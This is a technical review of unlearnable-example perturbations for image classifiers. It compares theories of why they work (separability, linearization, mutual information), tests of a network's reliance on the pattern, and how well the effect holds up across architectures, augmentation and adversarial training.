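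Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, which suits them to rules of this kind. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, tested several architectures on the autoregressive data. A three-layer fully connected network trained on this data reached 62.02% clean accuracy, compared with 62.12% after clean training. A ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 17.41%. So whether a pattern is an easy feature depends on the network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest calling the autoregressive perturbations "simple" rather than "linearly separable", because a two-layer convolutional network can separate them. "Simple" fits more of the evidence but is vaguer and harder to test.

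### Do the perturbations make networks more linear?

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that unlearnable examples make a deep network trained on them behave more like a linear classifier, which is too limited to recognise objects well.

The paper's own method uses only a linear surrogate f, with one weight per pixel value and class and no constants. After training f on the clean images, it computes a perturbation for each image by minimising

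λ·L(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ)·KL(f(x − δ), uniform),

with λ = 0.9 and changes of at most 8/255. The first term makes δ on its own look like class y to the surrogate. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which here measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal for all classes. Lowering it makes the perturbed image uninformative to the surrogate. The perturbed image is x − δ, not x + δ.

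Because the surrogate is linear, its scores for x − δ are its scores for x minus its scores for δ. Subtracting a δ that looks like a ship to the surrogate therefore lowers the photograph's "ship" score. In this respect the method resembles error-maximising noise, and a network later trained on the perturbed photographs has to learn to associate evidence against "ship" with the label "ship".

The method took 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 1,650 for error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100. The experimenters also added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test photographs, and the network gave the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time. A linear surrogate is evidently enough to design a strong shortcut, but these results don't show whether the trained network is close to linear.

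The paper tests this indirectly, by measuring how much accuracy a network loses after a single sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that such a step fools deep networks because they are nearly linear, so the paper treats a larger loss as a sign of greater linearity. The experiment compared a ResNet-18 trained on a CIFAR-10 training set with half its images perturbed to a control trained only on clean images. After a step of 1/255, accuracy fell from 89.73% to 45.33% for the first network and from 87.69% to 59.69% for the control. Networks trained on seven other kinds of unlearnable data also lost more accuracy than the control, at all four step sizes. Across the eight methods, the extra loss was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points.

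The pattern is consistent, but it has a simpler explanation. A network that bases its answers on changes of eight brightness levels has to be sensitive to small changes, whether or not its output is a linear function of the pixels. The paper reports that its perturbations generally enlarge the singular values of the matrix of output slopes, which means the trained networks are steeper, but not necessarily closer to linear. A more direct test of linearity would compare the actual change in output along a step with the change that the gradient predicts.

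The autoregressive data also count against the claim. They caused an extra loss of 25.15 points at 1/255, the second largest of the eight, but a linear map can't separate those perturbations by class, so the networks must have learned something nonlinear to use them.

A separate part of the paper asks what perturbed images contribute when others are clean. Let L_c and L_u be the average losses on the clean and perturbed images, and let α be the share that is perturbed. A small training step of size η changes the clean loss by approximately

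−η∇L_c · (α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c).

If the two gradients are at right angles, the first product is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². The perturbed images then don't affect learning from the clean ones. The paper assumes this right angle and supports the assumption with measurements. It fits the finding that training on 40% of the clean images gave 88.56% accuracy and that adding perturbed versions of the rest hardly changed this. The assumption isn't exact, though, because accuracy with 90% of the images perturbed was 74.81%, compared with 68.78% for the clean tenth alone. The network probably learned a little from the perturbed images.

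### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They split a network into a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer. Let Z be the features of a clean image and Z' the features of its perturbed version. Their mutual information is

I(Z, Z') = E[log(p(z, z') / (p(z)p(z')))],

where p(z, z') is the joint probability density and p(z) and p(z') are the separate ones. It is zero if Z and Z' are independent, and it grows as one becomes more informative about the other. If a network relies on the pattern alone, all perturbed ships have nearly the same features, and those features reveal little about which photograph lies underneath. The claim is that effective unlearnable examples work by reducing this quantity.

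Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimate the mutual information for each projection from a histogram, and average the results. They do this within each class, so the estimate doesn't simply reflect the shared label. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on each kind of data.

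| Perturbation | Clean accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random, sample-wise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own method | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Across ten kinds of perturbation, they report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the loss of accuracy and the fall in mutual information. Linear separability correlated much more weakly with the loss of accuracy, at 0.03 when they measured it on the perturbations and 0.28 when they measured it on the perturbed images. This counts against *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which argues that a network relies more on perturbations that are easier to separate. That paper's evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps, which it acknowledges represent the original space imperfectly.

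The comparison is slightly uneven because the figure of 0.78 includes random noise and the other two don't. Without random noise, the published values give 0.70. Leaving out the method that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information lowers this to 0.57, with only eight methods left. Mutual information still ranks the methods better than separability does, but the evidence for a close relationship is modest.

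The theory behind the account starts from an upper bound on the clean error rate,

R_clean ≤ R_perturbed − 4I(Z, Z') + 4H(Y) + D/2,

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels and D measures how far the two sets of features diverge. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that perturbing an image adds independent Gaussian noise to its features. It also assumes that averaging two images leaves at least as much uncertainty in the features as averaging their features does. Lower mutual information raises the bound, which permits more errors but doesn't force any. For ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2. Inserting mutual-information values of 0.5 to 0.7 would put the bound above 6, and an error rate can't exceed 1. (The estimates from projections aren't the same quantity as the full mutual information, so this is only a rough check.)

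A second theorem motivates the design method. If the perturbed features of each class are close to Gaussian, their mutual information with the clean features has an upper bound that falls as the perturbed features cluster more tightly. Zhu and colleagues therefore optimise the perturbations to make features similar within a class and different between classes. They alternate this step with training the surrogate. Without the similarity part of the objective, clean accuracy was 51.65% instead of 9.95%. In a more direct experiment, they added a penalty on estimated mutual information when generating error-minimising noise. Mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

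The two experiments support a causal link, but they can't isolate it because features that cluster tightly by class also make an excellent shortcut. A linear classifier could correctly label 99.89% of the resulting perturbations.

Results from adversarial training weaken the case further. Under ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.072 and clean accuracy by 70 percentage points. Under adversarial training, it lowered mutual information by 0.073 but accuracy by only half a point. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training, by 0.052 instead of 0.038. Subtracting the effect of random noise leaves a drop of 0.035 under ordinary training and 0.021 under adversarial training. This difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the difference in accuracy.

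The account is also limited because Zhu and colleagues measure mutual information after the network has finished training. A low value describes a network that disregards the photograph, but it doesn't explain why training produced that network. Researchers can check separability before training any network on the data, so it can at least help predict the result.

### Do networks really ignore the photographs?

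Low clean accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing about the photographs. As with the tinted images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean photographs, this time for networks saved after each pass through other perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. The best result for each was:

| Data used to train the inner layers | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
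|---|---|
| None (random values) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99% |

With adversarial poisoning, the features became more useful as training went on. This supports Fowl and colleagues' explanation that the network learns real features under the wrong labels. With random and autoregressive noise, the features were most useful early in training and then got worse. The network had started to learn from the photographs before it came to rely on the pattern.

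Only error-minimising noise comes close to preventing a classifier from learning any useful features, and whether it does depends on the architecture. A vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and compares them, reached 49.57% after training on the sample-wise version, against 37.40% with random inner layers.

Someone who already has about 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images may gain little from exploiting the protected data, because training a ResNet-18 from scratch on that many clean images gave 82.6% accuracy in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 68.78% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. The accuracies above still show that "learns the perturbation instead of the image" is too simple a description for several kinds of noise.

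### Which account explains which observation?

Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on error-minimising data and measured 32.09% clean accuracy, compared with 39.13% after clean training. It lost only seven points, while a ResNet-18 lost seventy. This is awkward for the idea of a linear shortcut, which one might expect to harm a linear classifier most. They explain the result through mutual information, arguing that a linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves, which a bounded perturbation can't change much. Another possible reason is that gradient descent builds a linear classifier's weights out of the training images, so the weights retain some of each class's average image, which still helps the classifier when the perturbation is absent.

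The other result concerns robust error-minimising perturbations, which designers compute with an adversarially trained surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found them fully separable. But when *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* moved them to other photographs, the trained network gave the perturbation's label only 17.97% of the time. The network seems to have learned something that depends on how a perturbation combines with the image it was made for, and none of the accounts describes this dependence.

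| Observation | Account that fits best |
|---|---|
| Random tints and synthetic blocks work without a surrogate | Separability, if the pattern is also large enough and survives crops |
| Sample-wise noise works although no two perturbations are equal | Separability |
| Autoregressive noise affects convolutional networks but hardly affects fully connected ones | Simplicity for the particular network |
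| Adversarial poisoning leaves useful features in the network | Real features attached to wrong labels |
| Trained networks are more sensitive to one gradient step | Linearization, or reliance on any faint feature |
| Some methods lower clean accuracy more than others | Mutual information, moderately well |
| Linear classifiers lose less accuracy than deep networks | Mutual information |
| Robust error-minimising noise loses its effect on other photographs | None of them |

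## How can reliance be measured, and what does it depend on?

Most of the accuracies so far were measured on test photographs without the pattern. A network that relies on the pattern does badly on them, but so does a network that has learned nothing useful. To measure reliance, a tester has to change only the pattern and check whether the prediction changes with it.

### Other causes of low clean accuracy

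In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images with transferable unlearnable examples, a variant of error-minimising noise, and measured a clean accuracy of 1.00%. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images of each of its 100 classes, so a network that gives every image the same label also scores exactly 1.00%. Clean accuracy alone therefore can't show whether this network uses the noise perfectly and falls back on one label when the noise is missing, or whether its training failed.

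Wrong labels can lower accuracy on clean images even when the classifier has no patch to rely on. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 30 passes, then began replacing the labels of automobiles, with probability one half, with the wrong label that the network currently scored highest. Average accuracy on clean automobiles fell to between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the mislabeling continued. In other runs, they kept the labels correct and added a faint patch to every automobile, and the average fell less, to between 58% and 78%.

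High accuracy is also misleading if the test images share the training images' shortcut. In a chest X-ray example from *Stable but Wrong*, all the training images of enlarged hearts had been taken from the front, and all the healthy ones from the back. The trained network correctly labelled 97.9% of the validation images, which had the same pairing, but only 39.6% of X-rays with the opposite pairing. Accuracy on a held-out part of an unlearnable dataset would be misleading for the same reason.

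### Adding the right pattern, the wrong pattern and a random one

Kim and Sandoval-Segura used a more direct test, which produced the figures for the tinted ships at the start. Each test image gets the pattern of its own class, the next class or a random class. If the pattern alone determines the classifier's answer, the accuracies should be 100%, 0% and 1/K respectively, where K is the number of classes. A random pattern matches the image's class with probability 1/K.

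For ten classes, three hypothetical networks would score as follows.

| Network | Correct pattern | Wrong pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the pattern | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Uses only the image and is right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Has learned nothing useful | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A high score with the correct pattern is little evidence of reliance by itself, since a good image classifier would also get one. The gap between the first two columns is the evidence for reliance.

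Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran the test on ResNet-18 networks trained on four kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data. For the blurred images, "adding" the chosen class's pattern means applying that class's filter, and for the autoregressive data it means generating a perturbation with that class's rule.

| Training data | Correct pattern | Next class's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 93.17% | 6.38% | 14.88% |
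| One changed pixel per class | 86.33% | 0.86% | 12.41% |
| Autoregressive | 100% | 0% | 10.40% |
| Four tints per class | 99.99% | 0.25% | 10.42% |

A simple model turns these accuracies into an estimate of reliance. Suppose the network follows the pattern on a share r of the images. On the rest it uses the photograph, and a share a of all images are ones that it gets right in this way. The three accuracies are then

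r + a, a, and r/K + a,

so r is the first minus the second. This gives about 100% for the autoregressive data and the tints, 87% for the blur and 85% for the single pixel.

The third accuracy can be used to check the model. The model predicts 15.1% for the blur, 10.0% for the autoregressive data and 10.2% for the tints, each within half a point of the measurement. For the single pixel it predicts 9.4%, but the measured accuracy was 12.41%. If a tenth of the random patterns were correct, accuracy with the wrong ones must have averaged about 4.2%, compared with 0.86% for the next class's pixel. Some wrong pixels evidently override the photograph less often than others, so a tester should try every wrong class, not just one.

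For the blurred data, clean accuracy also differs from accuracy on this test. The network's accuracy was 23.25% on unfiltered test images but only 6.38% when the next class's filter was applied. The network can recognise some photographs without a pattern, but adding a wrong pattern makes it misclassify most of them.

Sample-wise noise is harder to test because no ready-made pattern exists for a new photograph. A tester can borrow a perturbation from a training image, but this assumes it works the same way on other photographs. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, robust error-minimising noise mostly stopped working when it was moved to other images, so a classifier that scores poorly with borrowed noise may still rely on that noise in its original image. Removing the noise from the training images, as Fowl and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

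### How often the patch has to appear

In the four datasets above, every training image has a pattern. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) varied the share of images that have one. They took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the training dogs, presumably replacing the pixels under it. They tried 17 shares of dogs with the square, between 0% and 100%, and trained the same small convolutional network from scratch for each. Then they tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with it.

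Accuracy on both the ships and the dogs without the square fell as more training dogs had the square, but it fell much sooner on the ships, which the networks began to classify as dogs. The networks could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had it.

Testing on patched ships shows whether the square is enough to make the network answer "dog", and testing on unpatched dogs shows whether the network needs the square to give that answer. When 95% of the dogs have the square, about 250 of the 5,000 training dogs in CIFAR-10 are still clean, and the network can fit them only by learning something about dogs. But no training ship has the square, so nothing in the training data penalizes the network for treating the square as proof of a dog.

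Bacha and George also traced the networks' mistakes back to the training images. For a test image and a training image, they compute the gradients of the two losses with respect to the network's parameters and take the cosine of the angle between them:

S = cos(∇_θL_test, ∇_θL_train).

A small training step on the training image would lower the loss on the test image if S is positive and raise it if S is negative. The slope of S with respect to each pixel of the training image gives a map of the pixels that matter most to this effect.

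For each proportion of dogs with the square, Bacha and George took five ships that also had it and found the ten training images most harmful to each. The more dogs had the square, the more of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside it. This is a small sample, but a separate experiment supports the pixel scores. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the others with the dataset's average, and took one training step. This lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08.

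Looking at the training images matters because a map of a test image can't show a pattern that the image doesn't contain. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square on training images of sheep, and the network then often mistook unmarked sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the parts of a test image that influence the answer, highlighted the sheep, while the maps of the training images highlighted the square.

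### Adding a patch and then correcting for it

*Stable but Wrong* measures how many predictions change when only the patch changes. The patch adds 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the pixel values in a 4 × 4 square in the lower right corner. This is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual bound. The classifier, a ResNet-18, first trains on clean images and then continues training with the patch on every automobile.

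Adding the patch to 9,000 photographs of the other nine classes changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for the same network before it had trained on the patch. Almost all of the patch's effect therefore came from training.

These figures count every changed prediction, though, including those that changed from frog to cat, so the share of images that the patch turned into "automobile" could be well below 33.5%.

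The 33.5% also isn't typical of faint patches. The experimenters chose the strength of 0.10 because, in preliminary runs, it raised the share of changed predictions by at least 30 percentage points while leaving accuracy on automobiles at 40% or more. The rise was 12.7 points at 0.05, 32.7 at 0.10 and 41.8 at 0.15.

They then tried to undo the reliance with counterexamples. Half were images of other classes with the patch added and their true labels kept, and the other half were automobiles without the patch. The control used the same images, all without the patch. In both cases, training continued for five more passes, with 5,000 other training images mixed into each pass. The table shows the share of predictions that the patch still changed afterwards, calculated from the reported reductions.

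| Images added | With counterexamples | Same images without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

With 50 images, only about 25 of which had the patch, the share fell from 33.5% to about 10%. Accuracy on clean automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The control also improved, so further training accounts for more than a third of the reduction, but adding more images without the patch didn't help.

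The advantage of the counterexamples appeared in all five pairs of networks. The reported p-value of 0.03125 is 1/32, the lowest possible for a one-sided test of this kind with five pairs.

This makes the reliance look surprisingly easy to weaken, probably because the original training data contained nothing that contradicted it. But the experimenters could make counterexamples only because they knew what the patch looked like and where it was, which someone who downloads perturbed photographs usually doesn't know.

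### Patch size and number of patterns

Huang and colleagues' 2021 results are still the most detailed on how the design of error-minimising noise matters. The table lists the clean accuracies they measured with faint, randomly placed class-wise patches.

| Patch size | Share of the picture | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 87.23% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 19.19% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 26.42% |
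| 32 × 32 (full picture) | 100% | 16.42% |

The large drop between the first two patch sizes is consistent with the detection ratio in the previous section, which increases from 1.7 to 3.5. But ease of detection doesn't explain the rise from 19.19% to 26.42%, since a larger patch should be easier to detect.

One possible reason is that clean accuracy stops tracking reliance once it is this low. The networks trained with the three larger patches may all follow the patch almost every time. If so, their accuracy on clean images depends on what they do when the patch is missing, which training doesn't control. A difference of seven points could also be chance if each figure comes from a single network. The swap test would show whether these networks differ in reliance, and whether the network trained with 8 × 8 patches ignores them, which its 87.23% clean accuracy doesn't establish.

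The number of patterns per class matters less. Huang and colleagues generated two sets of class-wise patterns and gave each training image its class's pattern from one of the sets, as might happen if two groups of users protected their photographs separately. Clean accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single set. When they mixed random noise into a single set, accuracy was 14.94%, so the noise didn't stop the network from learning the pattern.

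### The share of perturbed images

Clean images in the training set make a much greater difference. Huang and colleagues perturbed a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained networks on the full set and on the clean images alone.

| Share perturbed | All images, sample-wise noise | All images, class-wise noise | Clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
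| 20% | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.42% | – |

With class-wise noise on 80% of the images, clean accuracy was still 87.23%. Perturbing the remaining 20% as well lowered it by another 71 points. (The 87.23% figure also appears for the 8 × 8 patch, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

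The last column suggests that the noise still works when it covers only part of the training set, and that the clean images keep accuracy high. Training on the clean fifth alone, 10,000 photographs, gave 84.30%. Adding the 40,000 perturbed images raised accuracy by only 2.93 points, to 87.23%. Had those images been clean, they would have added 10.65 points and brought accuracy to 94.95%. The noise therefore removed almost three quarters of the gain they would have provided.

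When Huang and colleagues trained a network on only the 40,000 perturbed images, its accuracy on clean images stayed low. The noise still prevents a network from learning much from the images that have it, but it can't stop the network from learning from clean images.

The networks probably learned a little from the perturbed images, since mixing them with clean ones gave higher accuracy than the clean images alone in all eight comparisons in the table. Extra training on the clean images can't explain this, because Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 60 passes through the data, so each clean image appeared equally often with or without the perturbed ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a similar gain with a different method. The individual gains are small, and the smallest could be chance.

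These results mean that a person's protected photographs contribute little to the model, but the model can still be accurate if enough other people's photographs are clean.

### Perturbing a single class

The effect is quite different when the perturbed images all belong to one class. In the earlier bird experiment, the network failed on clean birds even though only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images had the pattern, half the smallest share in the table. Sample-wise noise was somewhat less effective than class-wise noise but still made the class unlearnable.

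Reliance depends on how many clean examples of a class remain. If a random 80% of all training images have the noise, the network still trains on about 1,000 clean bird images. It has no clean bird images if the noise is added to all of them, and it can then identify every training bird by the noise.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a network that fails on one class from one that recognises all ten fairly well. A network that correctly classifies 95% of the images in nine classes but never recognises a bird has an overall accuracy of 85.5%, close to the second network's 87.23%. Researchers who perturb a single class need to report its accuracy separately.

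The loss of accuracy is largely limited to the perturbed classes. Huang and colleagues found this for birds and again when they made airplanes, cars, ships and trucks unlearnable with patterns computed from ImageNet. The network failed on those four classes, but its accuracy on the six animal classes didn't fall.

*Stable but Wrong* reports a milder case of reliance. Every automobile had the patch during the second part of training, yet the network still recognised 48.3% of automobiles without it. The difference could be because the network had already trained for 30 passes on clean automobiles, or because the patch was much smaller than Huang and colleagues' full-picture pattern.

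### Patterns as triggers

A network that classifies clean images correctly may still classify an image by an added pattern. Huang and colleagues tested for this by adding the patterns of wrong classes to clean test images. Security researchers call a pattern that changes a network's answer in this way a trigger.

Error-maximising patterns redirected more than 75% of predictions after appearing on 20% of the training images, while random and error-minimising patterns needed to appear on at least 80%. A network that ignored the pattern and was right 87% of the time would predict any particular wrong class for only about 1.4% of images, so a redirection rate of 75% is strong evidence that the network relies on the pattern.

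The error-maximising pattern for ships was computed to push photographs of ships away from the label "ship". There is no reason to expect an ordinary network to label a frog "ship" when the same pattern is added to it. The network has to learn that connection from perturbed ships labelled "ship". Error-maximising patterns can disturb networks that have never trained on them, but that effect can't easily explain their success here.

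The contents of the images may explain why the patterns need such different shares. When most training images are clean, the network learns to recognise ships from photographs. It can then recognise a ship with error-minimising noise in the same way, so it gains little from learning the pattern. Error-maximising noise makes a ship harder for the network to recognise, so learning that the pattern indicates a ship lowers its loss. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the network attends more to the noise in images with a high loss.

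These results are evidence against using low clean accuracy as a measure of reliance. When 20% of the images are perturbed, training on the clean images alone gives 93.75% accuracy, yet a network trained with error-maximising patterns follows the patterns most of the time. With error-minimising patterns on 80% of the images, clean accuracy was 87.23%, and at about this share the patterns began to redirect around three quarters of the predictions. Someone who tested either network only on clean photographs would probably conclude that the perturbation had failed.

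The patched ships in Bacha and George's experiment show the same thing on a smaller scale. Clean accuracy falls when a network needs the pattern to answer correctly, but a trigger works when the pattern is enough to produce an answer, even if the network doesn't need it. Both are forms of reliance.

### Changing the weights instead of the image

A network can also hold more knowledge about photographs than its answers show. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues look for this knowledge with a recovery test. They start with the weights θ of a network trained on unlearnable data and search for nearby weights θ' that make it more accurate on clean images. The search takes small gradient steps and projects the weights back whenever they leave the ball

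‖θ' − θ‖_2 ≤ η.

The projection is the same as for an l_2 bound on pixels, but it limits the change to the network's weights. In some of the experiments η is 0.4. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, would shift each weight by about 0.0001.

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to six kinds of unlearnable data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small changes to the weights restored a substantial part of the clean accuracy, and larger values of η restored more. Networks trained on adversarial poisoning recovered especially well. On ImageNet, networks trained with the one-pixel method or transferable unlearnable examples changed less, but they had less to recover because their clean accuracy was already about 56% to 57%, compared with 63.42% after clean training.

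Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearnable data are only a shallow obstacle to acquiring clean knowledge. On this view, the network learned useful features from the photographs but gives them little weight in its answers. The strong recovery of networks trained on adversarially poisoned data supports this, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found the most useful features in those networks when they retrained the last layer.

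However, a small change to the weights doesn't prove that the network already had the knowledge. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels also applies to weights, since millions of tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a large change in the output. So the recovery steps could have taught the network something new.

Comparison with a network that never saw the images helps to separate recovery from new learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise on all the images of one class, then applied machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training images from a finished model. They trained another network without that class. They then applied recovery to both networks, with the same limit on weight changes. After two of the three unlearning methods, recovery brought accuracy on clean images of the class close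 to that of a network trained on clean data. The network that had never seen the class recovered much less.

The difference suggests that the first network retained something from the perturbed images, even after an attempt to delete it. Part of that may be only a tendency to output the label, which the network trained without the class was never trained to output. But this alone is unlikely to produce an accuracy close to that of clean training, so the network had probably also learned something about what the photographs showed.

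## Does the effect survive other models and training methods?

A designer computes a perturbation for one surrogate model, one set of photographs and one training method. Someone who later trains on the images can change all three, and can also start from a network already trained to recognise photographs.

### Other architectures

Huang and colleagues made all the noise in their main experiments with a ResNet-18, then trained four networks on the perturbed images. ResNet-50 is a deeper network from the same family as ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and VGG-11 is a plain chain of layers. The four networks reach between 91% and 95% clean accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their clean accuracy after training on perturbed images.

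| Network | CIFAR-10, sample-wise | CIFAR-10, class-wise | CIFAR-100, sample-wise | CIFAR-100, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.93% | 16.42% | 14.81% | 3.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.89% | 13.45% | 12.19% | 3.80% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.25% | 14.71% | 13.71% | 4.75% |
| VGG-11 | 29.00% | 16.93% | 17.71% | 7.13% |

The noise harmed ResNet-50 slightly more than the network used to design it. A new model only has to be able to learn the pattern to be affected, and it has a full training run to do so, whereas an attack on a fixed model transfers only if the new model shares the old one's weaknesses.

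VGG-11 resisted the sample-wise noise best. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it reached 35.91% accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached only 8.22%. VGG-11 is the only one of the four models without connections that skip layers, which makes it the least similar to the surrogate. But it did no better than the others on the ImageNet subset, so this dissimilarity doesn't fully explain its resistance.

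Other kinds of noise transfer differently. Under the Bayes-error method of Zhang and colleagues, a VGG-19 was the most vulnerable network, with an accuracy of 18.14%, compared with 28.12% for a ResNet-18 and 30.54% for MobileNet v2, a small network for phones. Autoregressive noise is still the clearest failure of transfer, since it hardly affects fully connected networks.

### Other datasets

Huang and colleagues put ImageNet patterns on CIFAR-10 images, which brought clean accuracy down to about 10%. The patterns also had to work on new architectures, since two of the three networks were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121.

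The final accuracy is only limited evidence of transfer, because random class-wise noise also ruins a network's accuracy in the end. But random noise took about fifteen passes through the data to work, while the ImageNet patterns took only about one, so some of the benefit of optimisation carried over. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rest was lost because ImageNet's classes are narrower. A pattern that helps a surrogate recognise Siamese cats may work less well for cats in general.

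Their sample-wise test was easier because the noise stayed on the photographs it was made for. The test moved perturbed CIFAR-10 ships into CIFAR-100, so only the other classes changed.

### Augmentation

Augmentation randomly alters training images so that a network trains on more varied data. The experiments above already used the standard kinds (shifts, crops, flips and rotations). Huang and colleagues also tried four stronger kinds on CIFAR-10.

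| Augmentation | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Cutout (blanks a square) | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix (combines two images within a rectangle) | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment (contrast, brightness, sharpness, rotation, cutout) | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup (blends two whole images) | 58.51% | 17.63% |

Mixup draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and trains on

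x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j,

where each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0.5, a ship and a frog become a double exposure with the label "half ship, half frog". The perturbations blend in the same proportions.

Huang and colleagues report the large gap between the two columns without explaining it, but it probably comes from how the noise is shared. Suppose a linear detector gives the ship pattern a ship score of 1 and a frog score of 0, and the frog pattern the reverse. On the blend

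λδ_ship + (1 − λ)δ_frog,

its scores are λ and 1 − λ, exactly the blended label. The class-wise noise therefore remains a perfect predictor. It also remains strong enough to detect. At λ = 0.5 each pattern has half its strength, but blending two unrelated photographs also reduces their variation, by a factor of √2. The detection ratio for a full-picture pattern on CIFAR-10 falls only from 7.0 to 4.9.

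With sample-wise noise, some perturbations lie much further from the boundary between classes than others. If a ship's perturbation has a ship score of 3 and a frog's has a frog score of 1, an equal blend looks like three parts ship to one part frog, but its label is half ship and half frog. Photographs have the same problem, so the noise loses much of its advantage over them.

The CutMix result fits this account, because the noise keeps its full strength outside the rectangle. A test with two patterns per class also fits. Fast AutoAugment raised clean accuracy from 25.41% to 56.20% in that test, compared with a rise from 16.42% to 22.89% with one pattern per class. However, 56.20% is also higher than the 42.70% for sample-wise noise under the same augmentation, so sharing can't be the only factor.

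### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was developed to protect a classifier against small hostile changes to its inputs. Each training image first gets the perturbation that raises its loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖a_i‖_∞ ≤ ρ_a of L(f_θ(x_i + a_i), y_i).

Here a_i is the trainer's perturbation and ρ_a is its radius. On an unlearnable dataset, the image already contains the designer's perturbation δ_i, with radius ρ_u, so the network trains on x_i + δ_i + a_i.

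If ρ_a is at least as large as ρ_u, the trainer's perturbation can be −δ_i, which cancels the noise completely. If it is smaller, it can still weaken the noise. A linear detector with weights w gains at most ρ_u‖w‖_1 from the designer's pattern, by the dual-norm calculation earlier in the report, and the trainer's perturbation can take away ρ_a‖w‖_1. At most

(ρ_u − ρ_a)‖w‖_1

is left. A ship's shape involves much larger differences in brightness, so it survives, and the network lowers its loss by learning the shape.

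Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the noisy images with ρ_a = 8/255 and measured about 85% accuracy on clean images. They compared this with 94.95% for standard training on clean data and concluded that the noise still lowers accuracy somewhat. The correct baseline is adversarial training on clean images, because adversarial training lowers accuracy even without the noise. The ten-point difference therefore combines the effects of the noise and the training method.

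*Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that baseline for smaller radii. Each entry is the clean accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and all the noise has ρ_u = 8/255.

| Training data | Standard training | ρ_a = 1/255 | ρ_a = 2/255 | ρ_a = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 89.51% |
| Error-minimising | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 88.62% |
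| Adversarial poisoning | 22.51% | 92.16% | 90.53% | 88.02% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 14.28% | 25.41% | 48.16% |
| Stable error-minimising | 13.0% | 12.16% | 11.49% | 31.92% |

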